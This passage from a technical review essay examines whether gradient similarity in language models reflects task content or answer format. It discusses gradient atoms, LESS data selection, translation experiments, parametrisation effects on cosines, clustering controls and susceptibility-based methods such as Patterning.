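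Damage is less likely to explain a large increase, though the bulleted-list atom doesn't seem to have been very selective. Only about 60 of the 100 questions invited a bulleted list, so at 94% the model must have used bullets in most of its replies to the neutral questions too. This also casts doubt on Rosser's suggestion that a ceiling kept numbered lists, already at 58%, from rising, since bulleted lists rose far above the share of questions that invited them.

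*Gradient Atoms* compares the changed models only with the unchanged one. It reports no results for random weight changes of the same size, which would show how much of each fall comes from general damage. It also doesn't report whether the bulleted-list atom changes the number of yes/no answers or numbered lists, so the atoms' effects could be much broader than their labels.

We should also expect some success because of how gradients work. If an atom points along the gradient that examples with bulleted lists share, then subtracting it from the weights resembles a training step on those examples, so it should produce more bulleted lists whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for them. The signs of the coefficients should also predict which direction increases the behaviour, since subtracting an atom lowers the loss on examples with positive coefficients. Rosser treated the signs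 as arbitrary and tried both directions. Predicting the direction first would have been a stronger test.

Coherence predicted the size of the effect poorly. The yes/no atom had a coherence of 0.647 and raised its behaviour by 12 points, while the bulleted-list atom had a coherence of 0.103 and raised its behaviour by 61 points. How similar the examples' gradients are seems largely unrelated to how easily the model changes its behaviour.

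### Decomposing gradients in an image model

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate images from text. These models start from random noise, so the prompt "A picture of a cat" can produce many different cats. ELROND looks for the kinds of variation that one such prompt can produce.

It takes two images made from the same prompt, adds noise to the first and lets the model estimate a clean image from the result. The loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the second image. ELROND then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the vector that represents the word "cat" in the prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed. The gradient shows how changing this vector would move the output towards the second image. If f is the estimate, z the second image and J the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the word's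 vector, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(f − z)

Multiplying the difference between the images by Jᵀ removes any part that the word can't influence. ELROND collects 10,000 such gradients for each word and decomposes them using principal components or a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder resembles dictionary learning, but it uses a small network to compute the coefficients in one pass and keeps only the 32 largest. Adding one of the resulting directions to the word's vector changes the image, for instance by altering a car's style.

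Skierś and colleagues ran the control that *Gradient Atoms* lacks, comparing the directions they found with random directions of the same length. For five words, they measured the visual difference between images made before and after each change. The average difference was 0.223–0.288 for the discovered directions and 0.068–0.095 for the random ones. The discovered directions had about three times as much effect, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. But some of them had no clear meaning, and either barely changed the image or produced only strange textures.

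The number of directions an autoencoder uses depends partly on the size of its dictionary. For the word "monster", an autoencoder with room for 2,048 directions used 1,497, and one with room for 65,536 used 9,228. Neither figure should be read as the number of ways the model can vary a monster, and the same caution applies to the 500 gradient atoms.

Skierś and colleagues also ran a test on a small model trained on images of coloured shapes, where they knew exactly which attributes could vary. Squares varied only in their three colour values, and triangles also varied in size. The gradients gave the correct number of dimensions for both, three for squares and four for triangles. Circles varied in six ways (three colour values, size and two position coordinates), but the estimate was eight. Those eight dimensions covered nearly all of the six real ones.

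Moving along the two extra dimensions changed the image six to nine times as much as moving the same distance in random directions outside the recovered space, so they weren't just noise in the estimate. Skierś and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to directions that correspond to no attribute in its training data. A direction found from gradients can therefore pass a steering test, even against random controls, without representing anything the data was meant to teach.

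## Do similar gradients mean similar content or similar form?

Yes/no questions share a task (judging whether something is true) and a way of answering. If their gradients are similar, either could be the reason. Xia, Malladi and colleagues, who introduced LESS, thought that content mattered most, and that selecting examples by gradient similarity finds those that use the reasoning a task requires rather than those that share "surface form cues". Kim and colleagues list later studies that take a similar view, including some that treat clusters of gradients as task experts or as separate basic abilities.

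Other results suggest that similar gradients reflect similar form. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) shuffled the labels of one dataset, so that the answers kept their format but no longer fit their questions. The gradients early in fine-tuning still followed the format. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used gradients to search for harmless training examples that resembled harmful ones, and found lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

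Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the dispute because form and content are usually correlated in them. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so a method that matches factual content and one that matches the one-letter answer format would select much the same examples.

### Varying the task and the answer format separately

To separate content from form, Kim and colleagues rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting what a piece of code will output).

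| Format class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured output | JSON, a notation for data |

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer and compressed it with CountSketch. They left out the embedding and output tables so that answers would not look similar just because they shared tokens. As in QDG, shared tokens can still affect the gradients indirectly through the errors in the other layers.

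To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples and then corrected the result for noise. The correction assumes that each gradient, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a direction common to its dataset and independent noise. If c_A is the coherence of dataset A (the mean cosine between its own examples) and c_B is the coherence of dataset B, the noise shrinks the average cosine between the two datasets by a factor of √(c_A c_B). Dividing by this factor recovers the cosine between the two common directions:

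corrected cosine = average cosine / √(c_A c_B)

Suppose the average cosine between examples from two datasets is 0.08 and each dataset has a coherence of 0.2. The corrected cosine is 0.08/√(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.4. The raw 0.08 is not negligible, because even pairs of examples from the same dataset average only 0.2. However, the corrected figure describes whole datasets. A clustering algorithm works with individual examples, and their cosines across the two datasets still average 0.08.

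| What the two datasets share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Format class but not task | About 0.4 |
| Task but not format class | About 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average |

Gradient similarity never exceeded 0.03 for the 280 pairs of datasets that share neither task nor format class, and Kim and colleagues count similarities within 0.02 of zero as no alignment. Changing the format class therefore removed any measurable similarity between datasets with the same task.

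The 0.4 alignment must come from something that all the answers in a class have in common, such as the need to move probability from ordinary words to option labels. Answers that happen to use the same letter can't explain it, because alignment was high throughout each class, even between formats such as A–D and 1–4, whose answers share no tokens. Pairs with the same letter and pairs with different letters would also cancel out on average if the model already assigned its probability to the letters. In the earlier example with four equally likely options, the output-layer errors had a cosine of 1 for the same correct letter and −1/3 for different ones. If each letter is correct equally often, a quarter of pairs match, and the average is 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.

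"Format" in this experiment means more than the visible characters of the answer. A multiple-choice prompt also lists the options, and the model has to match an answer to its label, which it doesn't have to do when it writes JSON. Some of the alignment may therefore reflect shared computation that isn't specific to mathematics or science.

Gradients may still carry information about the task. Two samples from the same dataset would have a corrected cosine of 1, apart from sampling error, compared with about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format class. Much of a dataset's common direction is therefore specific to that dataset, and clustering examples that all have the same format might still separate tasks. Kim and colleagues did not find a direction for a task that stays the same when the format changes.

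They repeated the measurement on 29 checkpoints, including ten from the pretraining of an OLMo model (after 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens), ten from Pythia, and others from several stages of OLMo's later training. They also tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Across sizes from 1 to 13 billion parameters, datasets with the same format class were always more aligned than datasets with the same task. A model trained on only a billion tokens can hardly do school mathematics, so at that stage the alignment can't come from a skill it has already learned.

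The averages mostly reflect multiple-choice formats. For any two benchmarks, formats from the same class can be paired in 21 ways, and 16 of these involve the four-option formats. Only one involves JSON, where every answer also begins with the same few characters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that five English question-answering benchmarks and seven formats are a limited sample.

The averages could also hide similarity between two versions of the same question. If two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs contain two versions of the same question. If those pairs had a cosine of 0.2 and all the others had a cosine of zero, the average would be 0.003, or 0.016 after correction if both datasets had coherences of 0.2. That would count as no alignment. The result therefore applies to different questions from the same task, and two versions of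 one question could still have noticeably similar gradients.

### Which formats LESS selected

Kim and colleagues then examined data that LESS had selected. Xia and colleagues had published its selections for three benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and TyDiQA (questions in several languages). Each selection contained 13,533 examples, the top 5% of a pool that included no data from the three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues used a set of rules to sort the examples by answer format. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

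| Target | Target's answer format | Share of pool | Over-selection | Approximate share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

LESS favoured examples in each target's own format, and the pattern was stable across three random seeds. For MMLU, which has one-letter answers, LESS selected one-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but they were so rare that they still made up only 3% of the selection. The drop in long answers affected far more examples. Long answers made up 67.7% of the pool but only about 14% of the MMLU selection, or 0.2 times their pool share.

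The BBH figure depends on how the rules define step-by-step reasoning. One source consists of step-by-step solutions, but the rules labelled only 6% of its examples as step-by-step reasoning and most of the rest as long answers. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole source as step-by-step reasoning, the over-selection factor fell from 2.4 to 1.7. The rules' labels matched human labels on 27 of 30 examples, but this sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely.

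This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because form and content are still correlated in the pool. Step-by-step solutions may teach both the reasoning that BBH tests and its format, so LESS could have selected them for either one. The results are still consistent with the experiment's findings.

Kim and colleagues point out that data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores, so selecting for format isn't necessarily a mistake. They don't dispute LESS's gains, only the explanation for them. A model that writes a paragraph when the benchmark expects a letter can lose marks even if it knows the answer. Training it to reply with a letter lowers its loss on the target, and this drop in loss is what a gradient score predicts. The prediction can be correct even if the selected examples teach nothing about the subject.

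### Documents and their translations

In other settings, content matters more. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) changed the form of a text while keeping its meaning. They took 1,000 educational web texts, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens, and computed the gradient of the loss over the whole text with respect to all the model's weights. They then made altered copies of each text. Some were machine translations into Chinese, French or German. Others had 5% of characters swapped, 5% of words deleted or every other letter capitalized.

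For each text, they compared the cosine between the original and its altered copy with the cosine between unrelated English texts. For translations, this tests whether form or content matters more, because the unrelated texts share a language while the translated pair shares a meaning. In weaker models, form often mattered more. For several kinds of alteration, the copies were no closer to their originals than unrelated texts were to each other, and sometimes they were further away. In more capable models, the copies were consistently closer.

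Kazdan and colleagues summarize the comparison with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original and its altered copy have a higher cosine than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Early in training, the AUC was near 0.5, no better than guessing. It rose as training went on, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given level. AUC measures only how often one cosine exceeds the other, not by how much, so a high value doesn't show that most of the gradient reflects meaning. If every altered pair had a cosine of 0.11 and every unrelated pair 0.10, the AUC would be 1.

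The change may occur because gradients depend on what the model still gets wrong. A weak model makes many basic errors in French, so the gradient of a French text largely reflects the language. Once the model predicts common French words well, more of its remaining errors concern the subject of the text, and these may resemble the errors it makes on the English version.

To explain how such texts affect training, Kazdan and colleagues assume that the gradient of a text x with meaning z is the sum of three parts:

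g(x) = μ + δ_z + ξ_x

The global part μ is common to all texts, the semantic part δ_z is common to all versions of the same text, and the surface part ξ_x is specific to one version. ρ is the semantic part's share of the average squared length that remains after subtracting μ. If the surface parts of different versions are independent, then after subtracting μ, the cosine between the gradients of two versions is about ρ, and the cosine between those of unrelated texts is about zero. For example, if the semantic part accounts for 0.3 of the remaining squared length, two versions have a cosine of about 0.3.

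This split is an assumption, not something they measured, and it doesn't fit their results for weak models. Unrelated texts would share only μ, while two versions of a text would share both μ and δ_z, so on average the versions could never be less similar than unrelated texts. To allow for versions that are less similar, the split needs a fourth part, common to all texts in the same language. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first four numeric columns give each part's share of the squared length, and the last two give the resulting cosines.

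| Model | Global | Language | Meaning | Rest | Unrelated English texts | Text and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Capable | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

On this view, form and meaning both affect the gradients in each model, but their relative influence differs between the two. The same gradient method can therefore group texts by language in one model and by subject in another.

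It is less clear how much meaning the gradients capture. A translation keeps the original's numbers, paragraph breaks and often its names. It also keeps the topic, whereas the unrelated texts usually have different topics. A better test would compare each text with its own translation and with a translation of another text on the same topic.

Kazdan and colleagues conclude that capable models treat translations increasingly like repeated copies of the same document, which add less to training than new text would. They did not test this directly. Their training experiments used exact copies instead, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize translations.

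Studies that trace a model's outputs to its pretraining data also find connections beyond shared wording. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues found that the most influential texts were more abstractly related to the output in larger models than in smaller ones. But influence fell to almost nothing when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order, so form still mattered a great deal.

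In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied which pretraining documents influence a model's answers to simple mathematical questions. The influential documents often showed how to carry out a similar calculation, for instance with a formula or code, and usually did not contain the answer. This is good evidence that influence can depend on a procedure, though a page of worked formulas also tends to resemble a mathematical answer in form. Kim and colleagues consider these studies the closest support for the view that gradients measure content, but object that they measure how pretraining documents influence a model's outputs, whereas LESS compares fine-tuning examples with one another.

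### Why both results can hold

Differences between the two experiments could explain why form dominated in one and meaning mattered in the other, but neither group has tested this interpretation.

One difference is which tokens count towards the loss. Kim and colleagues used only the answer, which may be a single letter. The subject of the question then affects the gradient only indirectly. Kazdan and colleagues used every token of a text. In an article about volcanoes, the model has to predict words such as "lava" and "ash", so the subject affects the gradient directly, at many tokens.

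The pairs also differ in how much content they share. A document and its translation describe the same facts in the same order, whereas two GSM8K questions may both require multiplication but involve different numbers, objects and steps. Sharing a task is a much weaker connection than sharing content, and gradient similarity might reflect only the stronger one.

Model size seems a less likely explanation. Kazdan and colleagues found that meaning had a greater effect in larger models, but format still dominated at 13 billion parameters in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

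A single experiment could test both explanations. Researchers would take questions from several tasks, each with an answer of a few sentences, and prepare versions in two languages and two answer formats. For each version, they would compute one gradient from the answer alone and one from the whole text. They would compare three kinds of pairs that differ in both language and format: two versions of the same question, two questions from the same task, and two questions from different tasks.

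If the choice of loss is the main reason, pairs from the same task should become clearly more similar than pairs from different tasks when the loss covers the whole text. If the amount of shared content is the main reason, two versions of the same question should have similar gradients even when the loss covers only the answer, and pairs from the same task should stay near zero with either loss. Both explanations could be partly right. Kim and colleagues might be able to answer part of the question with the gradients they already computed, by averaging only the pairs that match a question with itself.

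### Are clusters of tasks really clusters of formats?

Many groups that researchers describe as tasks could also be formats. Rosser's gradient atoms include yes/no answers, bulleted lists and numbered lists, whose names describe formats. Short factual answers and simple arithmetic are harder to classify. Both would count as short answers under the rules Kim and colleagues used, yet they have separate atoms. Broad format classes therefore can't explain all the atoms, though a finer distinction, such as digits versus words, still could.

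Rewriting the questions would help show whether the arithmetic atom captures a type of task or a format. "What is 7 + 5?" and "Is 7 + 5 equal to 12?" require similar arithmetic, but the first answer is a number and the second is "yes". If the second question used the arithmetic atom, that would support Rosser's view that atoms capture types of task. If it used the yes/no atom instead, the arithmetic atom would look more like a format. The results of Kim and colleagues make this second outcome more likely. Those results apply less directly to the clusters in ELREA, which come from the loss on the prompt and so don't depend on the answer.

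Some groups fit neither description well. Schoenegger and Roth read the five nearest neighbours of selected examples under four attribution methods, in 60 comparisons. With gradients, the neighbours often had a similar structure or called for a similar kind of response, even when they shared few keywords. Refusals of unsafe requests often appeared alongside statements that information was missing and answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. These examples have different topics and formats, but in all of them the model does something other than solve a task. Text embeddings and the model's internal representations produced similar groups, so the pattern isn't specific to gradients. The check was small and relied on the researchers' own reading.

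Sridharan and colleagues argue that gradients reveal a similarity in learning that the text doesn't show. For each of 500 sentence pairs from a sentence-similarity benchmark, they compared the cosine similarity of the text embeddings with that of the LoRA gradients from Llama-2-7B. They describe the correlation as poor but give no figure.

A poor correlation leaves open what the gradients measure. They could reflect skills, as Sridharan and colleagues believe, or features of form that embeddings mostly ignore. They could also be too noisy to reflect anything reliably, since a single sentence has few tokens to average out the noise. The result is therefore compatible with the similarity between long documents and their translations.

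The typical words in Sridharan and colleagues' clusters also don't show whether similar gradients reflect content or form. One cluster's words include "explain", "because", "however" and "example", which suggests a style of explanation more than a subject. Two others involve mathematics. One includes "frac", "sqrt" and "align", which are commands in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, while the other includes "matrix", "loop" and "if/else". The researchers see a difference between formal presentation and algorithmic reasoning, but notation alone could also separate the two clusters. Rewriting the LaTeX solutions in plain words and recomputing their gradients would show whether they still cluster together.

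### Making data selection less sensitive to wording

The form of the prompt matters as well as the form of the answer. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the instructions for each target benchmark, keeping the problems and answers the same. For a mathematics problem, one version begins "Solve the following math problem" and another "Read the problem and give the answer". They selected the top 5% of a training pool separately with each version.

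Their proposed remedy, CIGA, compares gradients in only one layer. To choose the layer, they measure the average length of each layer's gradients (after the Adam adjustment used in LESS) and how much the gradients vary between versions of the same example. After putting both measures on a common scale, they subtract 0.7 times the variation from the length and pick the layer with the highest result. This was always a middle layer, between 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by text embeddings.

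The table shows how much the selections for different versions overlapped. Overlap is the number of examples in both selections as a percentage of the number in at least one, averaged over pairs of versions.

| Target | LESS, Llama-2 | CIGA, Llama-2 | LESS, Qwen3 | CIGA, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
| BBH | 68.9 | 71.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
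| GSM8K | 46.1 | 52.0 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| HellaSwag | 22.6 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 36.6 |
| Average | 48.2 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 48.7 |

An overlap of 48.2% means that about 65% of the examples in one selection also appear in the other, so rewording the instructions replaced about a third of the data LESS selected with Llama-2. On HellaSwag, where the model continues a short passage, it replaced almost two thirds. CIGA's selections were more stable in nine of the ten comparisons and clearly less stable in the tenth, TyDiQA with Qwen3.

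Most of the gain came from the choice of layer. With gradients alone, CIGA's average overlaps were already 56.4% and 47.0%. Models trained on CIGA's selections scored an average of 2.1 and 1.0 points higher than models trained on random selections, while LESS's selections improved scores by 0.7 and 0.6 points.

One rewording of the BBH prompt leaves out the task description, and one rewording of the MMLU prompt leaves out the subject. Some of the instability on those benchmarks may therefore be due to missing information rather than changed wording. The HellaSwag rewordings keep the whole passage and its ending, so they give clearer evidence of sensitivity to wording.

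CIGA targets the wording and layout of prompts, a different confound from the one Kim and colleagues studied. All five versions of an example have the same answer in the same format, so a layer whose gradients depended almost entirely on answer format could still look very stable under CIGA's layer score. DeGMatch doesn't clearly solve this problem either, since removing directions that most candidates share could leave the differences between formats in place. To target answer format, CIGA would need to pair the same question with a letter, a phrase and a JSON object as its answer, and look for a layer whose gradients stay similar across all three. Kim and colleagues averaged over the whole network apart from the embedding and output tables, so their results don't show whether such a layer exists.

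## When a cluster of gradients is not a mechanism

Examples with similar gradients do not necessarily share a mechanism, meaning the same internal steps from input to prediction, even if they differ in wording, answer format and output token. Michaud and colleagues inferred shared mechanisms from gradient similarity when they designed QDG, though they called this similarity a crude proxy. Unrelated computations can have similar gradients. Gradients from a single computation can also be dissimilar, for instance when a copying circuit predicts a different token each time, or when the model has already learned some of the examples and their gradients are mostly noise.

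### One function, many sets of weights

A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When a ReLU sits between two layers, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 3 triples the ReLU's outputs. Dividing the second layer's weights by 3 cancels this, so the network computes the same function. Each neuron still responds to the same inputs, so the mechanism hasn't changed either.

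But the gradients have changed. The first layer's weights are three times as large, so the same change to them has a third of the effect, and their gradients shrink by a factor of 3. The second layer's gradients grow by the same factor. Suppose the gradients of two examples have length 1 in each layer, and are identical in the first layer and orthogonal in the second.

| Network | Dot product | Squared length of each gradient | Cosine |
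|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.50 |
| First layer × 3, second ÷ 3 | 1/9 | 1/9 + 9 | 0.01 |
| First layer ÷ 3, second × 3 | 9 | 9 + 1/9 | 0.99 |

The same two examples can look unrelated or nearly identical, depending on the network. Each of the three cosines correctly describes how its network would train, since a step of a given size has different effects in each network, but none of them describes the function alone. Many different weight settings of a deep network can give the same function, as Wang and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning*.

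Language models have this freedom too. A LoRA layer computes (W + BA)a, so multiplying A by 3 and dividing B by 3 leaves its output unchanged, while B's gradient triples and A's falls to a third. These scales depend on the starting weights, the learning rate and weight decay, which have nothing to do with what two examples share. Clusters can still be meaningful because the scales are the same for all examples in one model, but how much each layer contributes to the cosine is partly arbitrary.

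Exact curvature preconditioning removes this dependence. When rescaling divides a weight's gradient by 3, it divides the curvature, a second derivative, by 9. The preconditioned feature is the gradient divided by the square root of the curvature, so the two changes cancel. More generally, if the old weights w and the new weights u are related by w = Tu, where T is an invertible matrix, the gradient becomes Tᵀg and the curvature matrix becomes TᵀHT. Then

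(Tᵀg)ᵀ(TᵀHT)⁻¹(Tᵀg') = gᵀH⁻¹g'

and every preconditioned dot product and cosine stays the same.

Practical methods only approximate this. They add a constant λ to the curvature, and λ stays the same when rescaling changes the curvature. If all the curvatures in the original network are 1 and λ is 0.1, the first rescaling in the table lowers the preconditioned cosine from 0.50 to 0.35, which is much better than 0.01 but still not invariant. Setting λ to a fraction of each layer's average curvature, as Liu and colleagues do, solves the problem when a whole layer is rescaled by one factor. But each neuron in a ReLU network can be rescaled by a different factor, and one λ per layer can't suit them all. EK-FAC also measures curvature along one set of directions in each layer, and those directions change when neurons are rescaled by different factors.

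In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser computes coherence from the original gradients to avoid artefacts of the compression, but this makes the scores depend on the relative scale of A and B.

Researchers can test for this dependence by rescaling a network in ways that leave its outputs unchanged, recomputing the gradients and repeating the clustering. If two examples no longer end up together, they were in the same cluster only because of the original scales.

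### Features that share weights

Superposition can also give unrelated examples similar gradients. According to this hypothesis, a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it can't give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025, *On the creation of narrow AI*).

Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a cosine of −0.5. If the errors are arranged the same way, two examples that use different features have a gradient cosine of (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, even though they share no computation. Only 12 of Rosser's 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.25.

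Real layers are much less crowded. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, and the product of two such cosines is about 0.0003. If features point in random directions, superposition should therefore add little to the gradient similarity between two predictions. It could add much more if a network stores related features in similar directions, because examples on related subjects would then have similar gradients even if the model handled them separately.

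*On the creation of narrow AI* includes experiments on the opposite problem, a single skill that takes up many weights. They extend the odd-or-even task from the work on quanta by letting several control bits be on at once, so the network has to combine all the data bits they select. The networks learned two families of subtasks, each with three simple subtasks and their combination. The researchers then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first family's combination.

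If each family had its own neurons, the pruning should have erased the second family and spared the first. Instead, accuracy on the first combination usually fell quickly, though with 1,000 more training steps it could recover from heavier pruning. Even at the heaviest pruning it could recover from, a little training often restored part of the second family too. The amount of overlap depended strongly on the random seed, and in some networks the pruning did remove the second family for good. Two skills can therefore share neurons in one network and use separate neurons in another that learned from the same data.

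The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much removing each one would change the loss on Python. After moderate retraining, pruning by this ranking worked no better than random pruning. This suggests that Python ability isn't located in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that can be found with this ranking.

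Python is a broad domain, though, and a narrower skill might be easier to locate. Retraining could also hide differences that existed just after pruning. A skill that involves many neurons can still correspond to a single direction in weight space, which is what POLCA and *Gradient Atoms* look for. The result is a good reason not to treat the largest entries in a cluster's gradient as the location of a mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about shared directions.

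Ablation can test either kind of claim. Researchers can switch off the proposed neurons, or undo the model's movement along the proposed direction, and measure the loss on cluster members held out when choosing those neurons or that direction. If the claim is correct, the loss should rise more on these members than on other examples that were equally easy for the model, and more than it does after random changes of the same size.

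### Clusters in data without groups

Algorithms such as k-means return as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain any groups. If the gradients are spread evenly around a circle and the user requests four clusters, k-means cuts the circle into four arcs. Two random points in the same arc have an average cosine of 0.81, compared with zero for two random points on the circle. Comparing the arcs with randomly chosen groups would therefore make them look like real groups.

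Running the algorithm again moves the cuts, but two points from the same arc still end up together about two thirds of the time, compared with a quarter for a random pair. Clusters can therefore be highly coherent and moderately stable even when the data has no real groups. A better baseline is artificial data without groups. Researchers can draw random vectors with the same average and covariance as the gradients, cluster them with the same settings, and check whether the real clusters are more coherent and stable than the artificial ones.

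In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Michaud and colleagues study how well spectral clustering recovers groups that do exist. Their toy model has 1,000 subtasks, and the ith subtask contains 1,000/i^α tokens, rounded down. Each subtask has a random centre, and each token's artificial gradient is its subtask's centre plus random noise. They vary the noise, the number of dimensions and the number of clusters.

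The version with the most dimensions (1,000) and the most noise best matched the cluster sizes from the language model. With 200 clusters, its size curve had the same sag and sudden drop. The true sizes follow a power law, so the clustering produced these distortions. The subtasks weren't hard to tell apart at this noise level, since two tokens from the same subtask have an expected cosine of 0.2, while tokens from different subtasks have cosines near zero, give or take 0.03. Part of the problem is that 200 clusters can't represent 1,000 subtasks, half of which contain only one token when α = 1.

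The measured slope depended on the number of clusters and the part of the curve where it was measured. Combining the curves for many numbers of clusters gave steadier results, but still left an error of about 0.2, which limits the estimate for language. The toy model shows that real groups plus noise can produce curves like those from the language model, but not that the language model has such groups, because every version of the toy model contains them.

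Stability across random seeds can mean several things. Restarting k-means tests only the clustering algorithm. Drawing a new sample of examples tests whether the clusters depend on the original sample. Retraining the model from a different seed is the most informative check, given how much the overlap between skills varied in the pruning experiments.

Clusters can also change during training. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), the source of the shuffled-label experiment described earlier, compared gradients on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients for the real data and for data with random labels had a cosine near 1. The cosine was about 0.2 after 400 steps, when the model answered "True" or "False" nearly every time. These are gradients of a whole dataset, so individual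 examples may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a useful control would be to teach the model the answer format with random labels before computing any gradients.

Another control separates format from content. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) divides a gradient into a shared part, a content part, a fixed offset for the format, and an interaction between format and content. Subtracting each format's average gradient removes the offset but not the interaction. If the interaction is large, the same question in two formats will still have different gradients after the subtraction. Writing every question in every format, much as Kim and colleagues did, allows an estimate of the interaction's size. For single-token predictions, the equivalent control is to compare a cluster only with other predictions of the same token.

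Labels need a separate check, because a person can usually find something in common among a group of examples. Rosser's 50 most coherent atoms include ones labeled as short factual answers, single-entity factual answers, short phrase answers and concise direct answers, and many documents would fit all four. A blind test would give readers the labels and examples that weren't used to write them, then ask which cluster each example belongs to. Some of the labels should come from random groups, to give a baseline for the readers' accuracy.

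### Training on one cluster

If a cluster represents a skill, training on some of its members should improve performance on the others more than on examples outside the cluster with the same output tokens and answer format. One small training step proves little, because similar gradients already imply that the loss on the other members will fall. Training has to continue well past the point where the first-order approximation is accurate, and the test should include members that look different from the training examples.

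A real skill can fail this test if it depends on other skills. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, one combined task was to work out whether the sum of 16 bits was odd or even. None of 40 networks learned it from examples of that task alone, even after two billion samples, but 27 of 40 did when training also included the four simple subtasks. Starting from a model that already has the simpler skills would avoid this problem.

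Wang and Murfet came close to running such a test. They changed how much certain tokens counted in training and watched which circuits formed, but they chose the tokens by their susceptibilities.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a susceptibility for each pair of a model component, such as an attention head, and a token prediction. They estimate it in three steps:

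1. Let the head's weights wander near their trained values, favouring settings with a low overall loss, while all other weights stay fixed.
2. At each setting, record how much the overall loss L has risen (φ) and how far the loss on the chosen token, ℓ, lies above L.
3. Compute χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Up to a constant factor, χ is the rate at which the average of φ would change if the training data gave slightly more weight to that token. Once the average over tokens is subtracted, a negative value suggests the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests it works against the prediction. A model with 16 heads has 16 such numbers for each token, instead of a gradient with millions of entries. Susceptibilities also describe how losses vary over a neighbourhood of the trained weights, whereas a gradient gives the slope at a single point, so susceptibilities can be informative even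 when a token's gradient is zero.

*Towards Spectroscopy* clusters the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a small language model, and reports 510 clusters. The algorithm rejects a group if too many of the group's links lead outside it, so some tokens may be left unclustered. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" fall into the same one. The output token alone can't explain these groupings, but the text around the two kinds of asterisk also differs. About half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in a larger Pythia model.

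The clusters also held together, unlike random sets of tokens, when the researchers computed susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one small model. But all these models learned from the same data, so a recurring cluster could be a pattern in the text that each model processes differently.

Susceptibilities also depend on how the network is parametrised. Baker and colleagues keep the sampled weights near the trained ones by penalising the squared distance between them, and rescaling the layers changes that distance. They also found very little correlation between susceptibilities and the change in loss after an ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablations don't, but it also means that a susceptibility can't be used to measure how much a prediction depends on a head. *Response-Relevant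 Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) objects that the approach doesn't test whether a response is reproducible, since it samples around a checkpoint instead of continuing training several times.

### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

*Patterning* works in the other direction, starting with a desired change in a model's components and using the susceptibilities to calculate which training examples to weight more or less heavily. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) later applied the idea to reward models, which score answers according to human preferences.

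In one experiment, Wang and Murfet used a two-layer transformer with three million parameters. Earlier work had linked one pattern in its susceptibilities to induction, the copying of sequences from earlier in the text. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the tokens most associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. At a weight of 0, the attention heads that perform induction almost completely failed to form. At higher weights they formed sooner, and models trained at a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

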